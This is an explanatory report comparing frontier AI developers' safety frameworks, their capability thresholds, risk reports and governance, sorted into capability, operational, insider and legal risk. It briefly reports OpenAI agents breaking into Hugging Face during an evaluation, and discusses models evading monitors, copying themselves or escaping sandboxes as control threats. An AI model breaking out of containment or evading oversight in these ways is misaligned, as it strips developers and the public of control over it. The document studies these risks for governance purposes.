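# The scope of AI developers' safety programs: capability, operational, insider and legal risks

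## What safety frameworks are, and the four kinds of risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy in which the company states which severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, identifies nine recurring elements in these documents, from capability thresholds to rules for updating the policy.

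The numerical threshold for "severe" harm varies widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. An attack that caused five billion dollars in damage would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

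### How a framework works

Developers tie these policies to capabilities because they cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. In a text for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous ability, such as supersonic speed. Carmakers would then have to inspect every new model and decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result.

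OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is a good example because the company wrote down every stage. For biological weapons, OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what with an AI model's help and how that would lead to severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, some analysts start with a catastrophe and ask where a model would help to cause it, and others start with a model's abilities and ask where they might lead. In biology, much of the worry is about a person with basic technical training who could not make a known pathogen alone.

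OpenAI turns that worry into capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards once reached. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives such a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

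OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, because refusals would hide what a determined adversary could get out of the model. It starts with automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. If doubt remains, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warns that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every identified risk reliably, and suggests setting thresholds low to leave a margin for error.

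If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, give access only to customers it trusts, and protect the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI staff then write a report that matches each path to harm with the safeguards against it, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place.

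The last step is deciding whether to release the model. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. A model at High can't be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems.

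The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and values it because developers need not adopt heavy safeguards before a danger exists. If no test result triggers the safeguards, the structure does not require anyone to add them, and it has no clear place for failures that have little to do with the model's measured ability.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic (2023) was the first major company to act on it, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. The company modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens and promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and tracked four categories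 of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text of that promise, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allowed a wider range of risk thresholds than the companies mostly used. Thresholds could be based on model capabilities, but also on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which a model runs. The companies also promised to invest in safeguards against insider threats, but this promise is in a separate list of good practices, not among the numbered commitments on risk thresholds.

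Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Of the other eight signatories, six had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Safety frameworks change often, so any statement about them needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

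### Four kinds of risk

A capability risk arises from what a model can do or help someone do, and a developer assesses it by testing the model. The standard example is a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. Loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, is partly a capability risk, since developers can test whether a model has abilities it would require, such as copying itself to other servers or evading a monitor.

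An operational risk arises from how a model is trained, tested, released, monitored and used, including failures of process and equipment. Suppose a team tests a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but someone has left a route to the internet open. The mistake is in the set-up, though the model's skill makes it dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Operational risk also covers much of what can go wrong in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release.

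An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor, steals, misuses or tampers with a model, whether by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. For example, a contractor who works on training data might take a bribe to remove the examples that teach a model to refuse requests for malware. The main defence is access control, which consists of the rules and technical measures that determine who may use or copy a model, and with which permissions. Access control is not enough on its own, because the contractor in this example is authorised to open the training data.

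Legal exposure means the fines, court orders, damages and investigations a developer may face for what it or its models do, or for what it has said about safety. Under Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it. A company that promises a test before each release and then skips one therefore takes on legal risk, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

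A single incident can involve more than one of these kinds of risk, because "capability" describes the model, "operational" the way people handle it, and "insider" the person who does the damage. Legal risk differs from the other three because the loss falls on the developer, and it often follows from one of them. Risks can also be divided in other ways. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic separated "deployment risks", which come from using a powerful model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. It still addressed all four kinds to some extent. It set capability levels, considered a model that escapes during internal use, promised a programme to detect insider threats, and acknowledged that even its existing models posed legal risks.

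### One theft under four descriptions

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it. Its testers have found that it can break into well-defended networks with almost no human help. A research engineer moved to another project months ago, but nobody withdrew her permission to read the weights. She copies them and sells them. The system logs the transfer, but no one reads the log. The buyers train away the model's refusals and use it to shut down a chain of hospitals.

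The evaluation team sees a capability risk that it measured correctly and that has now materialized. The people who run the company's systems see a permission that stayed active after the job it was for had ended, and an alarm that nobody received. The security office sees an insider who stole for money. The lawyers face the hospitals' claims for damages and, in California, a question about the framework itself, because Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from transfer "by internal or external parties".

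Small changes to the story would change its classification. If the model had been weak, the company would still have lost a trade secret, but the theft would have done little harm to anyone else. If a foreign intelligence service had broken in from outside, the theft would not have been an insider threat, but the other three descriptions would still apply.

In this story, the developer never reaches the release decision that the whole procedure leads to. The safeguards planned for release would not have helped either, because, as METR points out, they work only while the developer keeps the weights. A framework like OpenAI's is still relevant, because a High rating in cybersecurity would have required the company to tighten its security controls during development. Whether those controls would have caught this engineer depends on work that the evaluation team does not do.

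### Who looks after each kind

Companies usually assign capability risk to an evaluation team, operational risk to engineering and product operations, insider threats to the security office, and legal exposure to the legal department. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a Preparedness team ran the tests and a Security team protected the models. The Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The company also listed teams that Preparedness would consult, such as Safety Systems and Policy Research, but the list did not include a legal department.

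Operational risk is harder to assign to a single team. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor models in production, act against misuse and pass what they learn back to the upstream safety teams. Engineers largely handle training clusters and test environments. By November 2026, OpenAI had also introduced safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Responsibility for insider threats is clearer, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* lists programmes to detect them among the ordinary duties of a firm's security staff.

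### Managed, but absent from the framework

Because of this division of labour, a company can handle a risk competently and still leave it out of its safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny for the most extreme risks, on top of the broader policies that many developers already have. Anthropic's first policy likewise left misinformation, bias and customer privacy to other work. It is also sometimes better for a company to keep its precautions secret. Publishing exactly how it watches its staff would show potential thieves how to avoid being caught, and the Seoul commitments exempt signatories from disclosures that would increase risk.

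In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk under its safety framework. In the company's worked example, a model that scored "high" for persuasion could not be released until safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the new criteria for inclusion. The company kept its rules against using its products for political manipulation, and continued to study how persuasive its models are and to investigate influence operations. That may well be a sensible way to manage the problem, but the framework no longer commits OpenAI to measure persuasion before a release, or to hold a model back because of the result.

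Outsiders can see when a commitment has disappeared from a safety framework, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company's work elsewhere makes up for it. Its absence therefore matters to customers, legislators and the public even when the company is doing a good job. It matters more under a law such as Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to comply with what they have written in their frameworks but not with promises in an internal security manual.

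*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers used would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median score. The frameworks have become fuller since then, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

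## What the published frameworks cover in 2026

How much a framework leaves out varies by company and often by version. The table below compares eight developers on five points: the capability areas they track, whether their rules apply before release and inside the company, whether they limit who gets access, whether they treat their own staff as possible attackers, and whether they mention legal duties.

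The Anthropic row is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the Google DeepMind row is based on version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The other six rows are based mainly on METR's December 2025 comparison, so they omit any later changes. METR checked the policies for nine elements, which don't include insiders or legal duties. It grouped access limits with other release safeguards, and it found safeguards from this group in every policy. A dash means that METR did not score a point separately, though the company may still cover it.

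METR has no element for internal deployment either. The closest one is whether a company states conditions under which it would stop developing a model, since these can apply before anyone outside the company uses the model.

| Company and framework | Capability areas | Before release and inside the company | Limits on access | Insiders | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Published risk analysis for major releases and for some internal models | Yes; trusted users can get exemptions from filters | Yes, in plans to monitor internal development | Left to separate documents |
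| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Conditions for halting release and development | Possible safeguard: trusted customers only | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Tests before first external release; some rules also cover high-risk internal use | User verification is one option | Yes, in its recommended security levels | Legal and compliance reviews, in one sentence |
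| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (as of December 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Conditions for halting release and development | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Conditions for halting release and development | – | – | – |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; automated AI research | Conditions for halting release only | – | – | – |
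| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyber; loss of control | Conditions for halting release only | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (as of December 2025) | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; unlawful discrimination at scale | Conditions for halting development only | – | – | Tracks one risk defined by law |

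None of the twelve policies in METR's full comparison comes from a Chinese developer.

### Anthropic's rewrite

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it.

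Anthropic's reason is that no single company controls the total risk. If a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is open to abuse, since every developer can cite the risk from the others. Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of it. If it finds the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and say what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight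 body, must approve it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match their protections, and delay until it has done so. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which some developers are careless. Anthropic has promised no delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" one.

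Anthropic has since delayed work when the policy did not clearly require it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. He argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause after ending its old promise, but this pause was at its own discretion, and competitors or customers could not have held the company to it.

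The rewrite also removed the fixed lists of controls that earlier versions attached to future safety levels, because Anthropic had found them too rigid. Anthropic now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. The old approach had also become harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its old threshold for AI research was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. But precise rules are easier to check than the strength of an argument. Under the first version of the policy, for example, Anthropic could report that it had finished a round of tests three days late.

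#### Plans and recommendations

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic recommends much stricter protections for the industry against novel chemical and biological weapons than it has promised to apply itself. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting rare specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers. For the industry, it recommends that a developer be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the model's safeguards reliably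 or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A company also meets it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

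"Dramatically" means at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the rate means something like an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because doubling the input does not always double progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

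On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. In a filing to American securities regulators, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document published the day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

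A few days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

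Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. But Anthropic based its November declaration on models it expects to build, so the policy's wording leaves it unclear whether this requirement has taken effect.

#### Risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released. It also covers internal models, which only Anthropic's staff use, if they could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) The report automatically includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies a riskier internal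 model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

For each threat, Anthropic must present evidence of what its models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, assess the residual risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also say where its practice has departed from what the previous report described. This last requirement extends beyond capability testing, because Anthropic would have to report that staff had switched off a safeguard for two weeks even if no model had changed.

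Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues in its chapter on misaligned models that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It then argues that Anthropic's safeguards would be likely, or at least somewhat likely, to limit the harm if one of these judgements were wrong. An appendix covers the monitoring of internal use, the security of the weights, and the sandboxes in which Anthropic trains and tests models. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

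Anthropic's reporting covers operational matters, but largely as defences against a misaligned model. The risk that a deceptive model might break out of a sandbox clearly belongs in such a report, but it is less clear where the report would cover a sandbox that a tired engineer had set up wrongly.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and they can object if they think the public version is misleading. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

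The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat what all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme could find together. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September.

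The goal and its test are both fairly specific, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But Anthropic also set the goal, ran the test and judged the result. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, makes the same complaint about the new documents in general. It welcomes the added transparency but notes that this still relies largely on self-reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. It worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without replacing them.

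### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google has kept more of the older structure. Its framework centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set these levels, Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determine the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so.

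Someone of modest means who wants to carry out a chemical attack has to choose a substance, make it and release it, and without help he would fail at one or more of these steps. The relevant capability is whatever would get him past the steps where he would fail. Google therefore defines its level for such weapons by results. A model reaches that level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

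This method is appealing because it also identifies models that need no special treatment. If a model lacks a capability that every dangerous path requires, it shouldn't be able to contribute much to the harm. Google accordingly deems a model that reaches none of its critical levels acceptable for further development and release. This inference holds only if Google has found all the important paths and its tests would reveal the capability. To guard against poor tests, Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it tries to test models with the tools that real users would have. Missing paths are a harder problem, and Google can only promise to keep looking for new ones.

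Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant harm that falls short of severe. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for misalignment. Google applies the same kind of process to them but requires less. For example, it requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, only for models at critical levels.

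#### Why misuse and misalignment are separate

Google separates misuse from misalignment because they cause harm in different ways. Misuse requires a person to obtain a released or stolen model and use it to harm others. Outsiders can't do this while the model stays inside Google, so Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external releases. It believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to address misuse by employees.

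Google's tracked level for misalignment covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Such a model could do damage inside the company before it is released, so Google extends this part of the framework to high-risk internal deployments. It lists monitoring a model's written reasoning as one possible measure.

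The two parts also call for different evidence. For misuse, Google considers how hard the safeguards are to bypass and how often people have attempted similar abuse. For misalignment, it also considers the model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. Google can accept the risk if a model at the tracked level is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the bad intentions would be the user's.

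Protection of the weights serves both purposes. It keeps thieves out, and it can also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

Version 3.0 of Google's framework had separate critical levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, as METR recorded. In version 3.1, Google combined research and misalignment, reasoning that a model that greatly speeds up AI research could make every other danger harder to manage. Misalignment by itself now has only a tracked level, and the critical levels in this part of the framework are about research.

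A model reaches the lower of these research levels when people have used it to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. Google recommends level 3 on the RAND scale for such a model, and level 4 for one that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, because a thief could use it to build something much more powerful. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends only an enhanced version of level 2. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but it expects automated defences to help if someone steals one, and judges that tighter security would hold back innovation too much. Another company could reasonably weigh the danger against the lost innovation differently.

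### Agreements, differences and empty cells

All eight companies track chemical or biological weapons. Five track AI research or self-improvement: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. All except Anthropic track cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for them, though METR had listed cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2. Anthropic may still cover cyberattacks in its risk reports, which must address the four listed threats and can address others.

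The lists differ beyond this common core. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI name misalignment or loss of control as a risk, and Microsoft's advanced autonomy category may overlap with it. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA still track persuasion or manipulation.

Two companies that name the same danger may measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, while Google compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so an ability already available elsewhere should count for less.

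The frameworks also use different labels. OpenAI calls someone with a basic technical education a "novice", while Microsoft calls the same person "medium-skilled", although both companies rate a model High if it gives such a person meaningful help with a known biological threat. Comparing two frameworks by their headings makes them seem to agree more than they do.

The companies' policies also differ in what they require after a bad test result. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting both release and development in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development, while NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but not release. xAI and NVIDIA were the only two of the eight with neither a timetable for testing nor a commitment to bring out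 a model's full abilities during tests. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which makes its thresholds easy to check, but a score below the limit is less reassuring if testers did not try hard to bring out the model's abilities.

In both of the 2026 documents, the company's safeguards depend on its competitors' behaviour as well as its own model's capabilities. Google may count the extra risk from a release as low if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, and it may accept weaker security for the same reason.

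The columns for insiders and legal duties are the emptiest in the table. The dashes for six of the companies are there because METR left both subjects out of its list of elements, which suggests that neither was a standard part of a framework in 2025. Anthropic and Google do mention insiders. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and search them for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. Google lists dedicated insider-risk teams among the measures that may belong to its enhanced security level.

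The frameworks contain very little on legal duties. Google mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" in its short governance section but gives no detail. NVIDIA's entry on unlawful discrimination covers harm its models might do to others and includes no plan for the company's own liability. Anthropic is the most explicit about the limits of its main safety policy. It does not want to expand the policy "to address every obligation we face", and will use other documents where the law requires more. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense, and a separate compliance framework deals with the numerical definition in California's Senate Bill 53. An event could therefore be catastrophic under that law without being the kind of catastrophe the policy is about.

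## The case for tracking only a few severe, measurable capabilities

Like Anthropic, some other developers want to keep their main safety policies short. The fullest defences of a short list of risks come from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which explains how the Forum's members choose which risks to include in their frameworks.

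### Why a short list might be safer

Developers have limited attention and money, so a company that put every complaint about its products through the full procedure would have less of both for the few dangers that could kill thousands of people. Finding out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen can require scarce experts and laboratory studies. Safeguards are expensive too. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI set its bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Forum adds that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

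The worst harms also leave little chance to learn from mistakes. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can correct the model and compensate customers who complain, but a pathogen may spread before anyone notices it, and nobody can undo the deaths. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers therefore need to prepare for such harms with rules on when to limit a release or stop development. Writing the rules early also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards after a disappointing test result just before a launch.

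People agree more about extreme harms than about most others. According to the Forum, governments in different countries generally recognise these dangers, while culture may shape how people see other risks from AI. Almost everyone would call a nerve gas attack a disaster, but people agree much less about when a persuasive political message becomes manipulation, so any limit a company set on manipulation would be controversial.

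Finally, a short list need not leave other risks unmanaged. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how OpenAI divides the work between two public documents. The Preparedness Framework deals with risks from frontier capabilities, and the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds and called on leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new one, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The aim is to stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. This is another reason to prefer measurable capabilities, since competitors can hardly hold each other to a threshold that none of them can measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a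 model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. But it acknowledged that such scores do not show whether people can control a model, and it would first ask developers to prove that they can monitor their systems well enough.

### The three tracked categories

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

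In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automating the search for useful security flaws. A criminal gang with ten skilled hackers can attack a limited number of companies at once, but with such a model it might attack hundreds. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

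For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a research agent better than any human scientist or by the speed of progress. Progress would be fast enough if a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of 20) and OpenAI sustained that pace for several months.

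OpenAI tracks faster research, even though it does not kill anyone by itself, because new capabilities could outpace the company's oversight and people might then lose control of the system.

In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was working on a rewrite in August 2026, shortly before it gave Astra that rating. On 5 November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker,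 rated as high severity. This is good evidence for the short list, because OpenAI had been tracking this danger since 2023, long before its models could do anything like this.

### Which models the rules cover

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risk. It gives four examples:

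- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only inside OpenAI
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as a release of its weights
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, whose abilities have grown unexpectedly

If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company also picks a version to examine before release. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

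These rules save effort, but OpenAI has to estimate what a model can do before deciding whether to test it. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model below High (trains it further for a particular purpose), the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

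OpenAI also has a good deal of discretion once a model is covered. Version 2 dropped the rule that a model had to score "medium" or below before release. The advisory group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive or his delegate can decide without the group, subject to the board. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework requests evaluations but does not strictly demand any. That reading is harsh, since almost any company policy leaves the final decision to somebody. Still, the case for a short list depends partly on rules that companies keep under pressure, and OpenAI has defined what triggers the safeguards more firmly than what makes them sufficient.

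OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when developers count only the risk they add to what is already available. Suppose each new model raises the chance of an attack by 5 per cent over the previous one. No single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the chance by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). OpenAI's biology threshold makes this less likely because it always compares a model with the tools of 2021. The clause about competitors is more vulnerable to it, although OpenAI's promise to consider the overall risk should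 limit the creep.

### Five tests for the list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible account of the threat ends in harm that meets OpenAI's definition.
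4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, on that scale, at that cost or with those people, using existing tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

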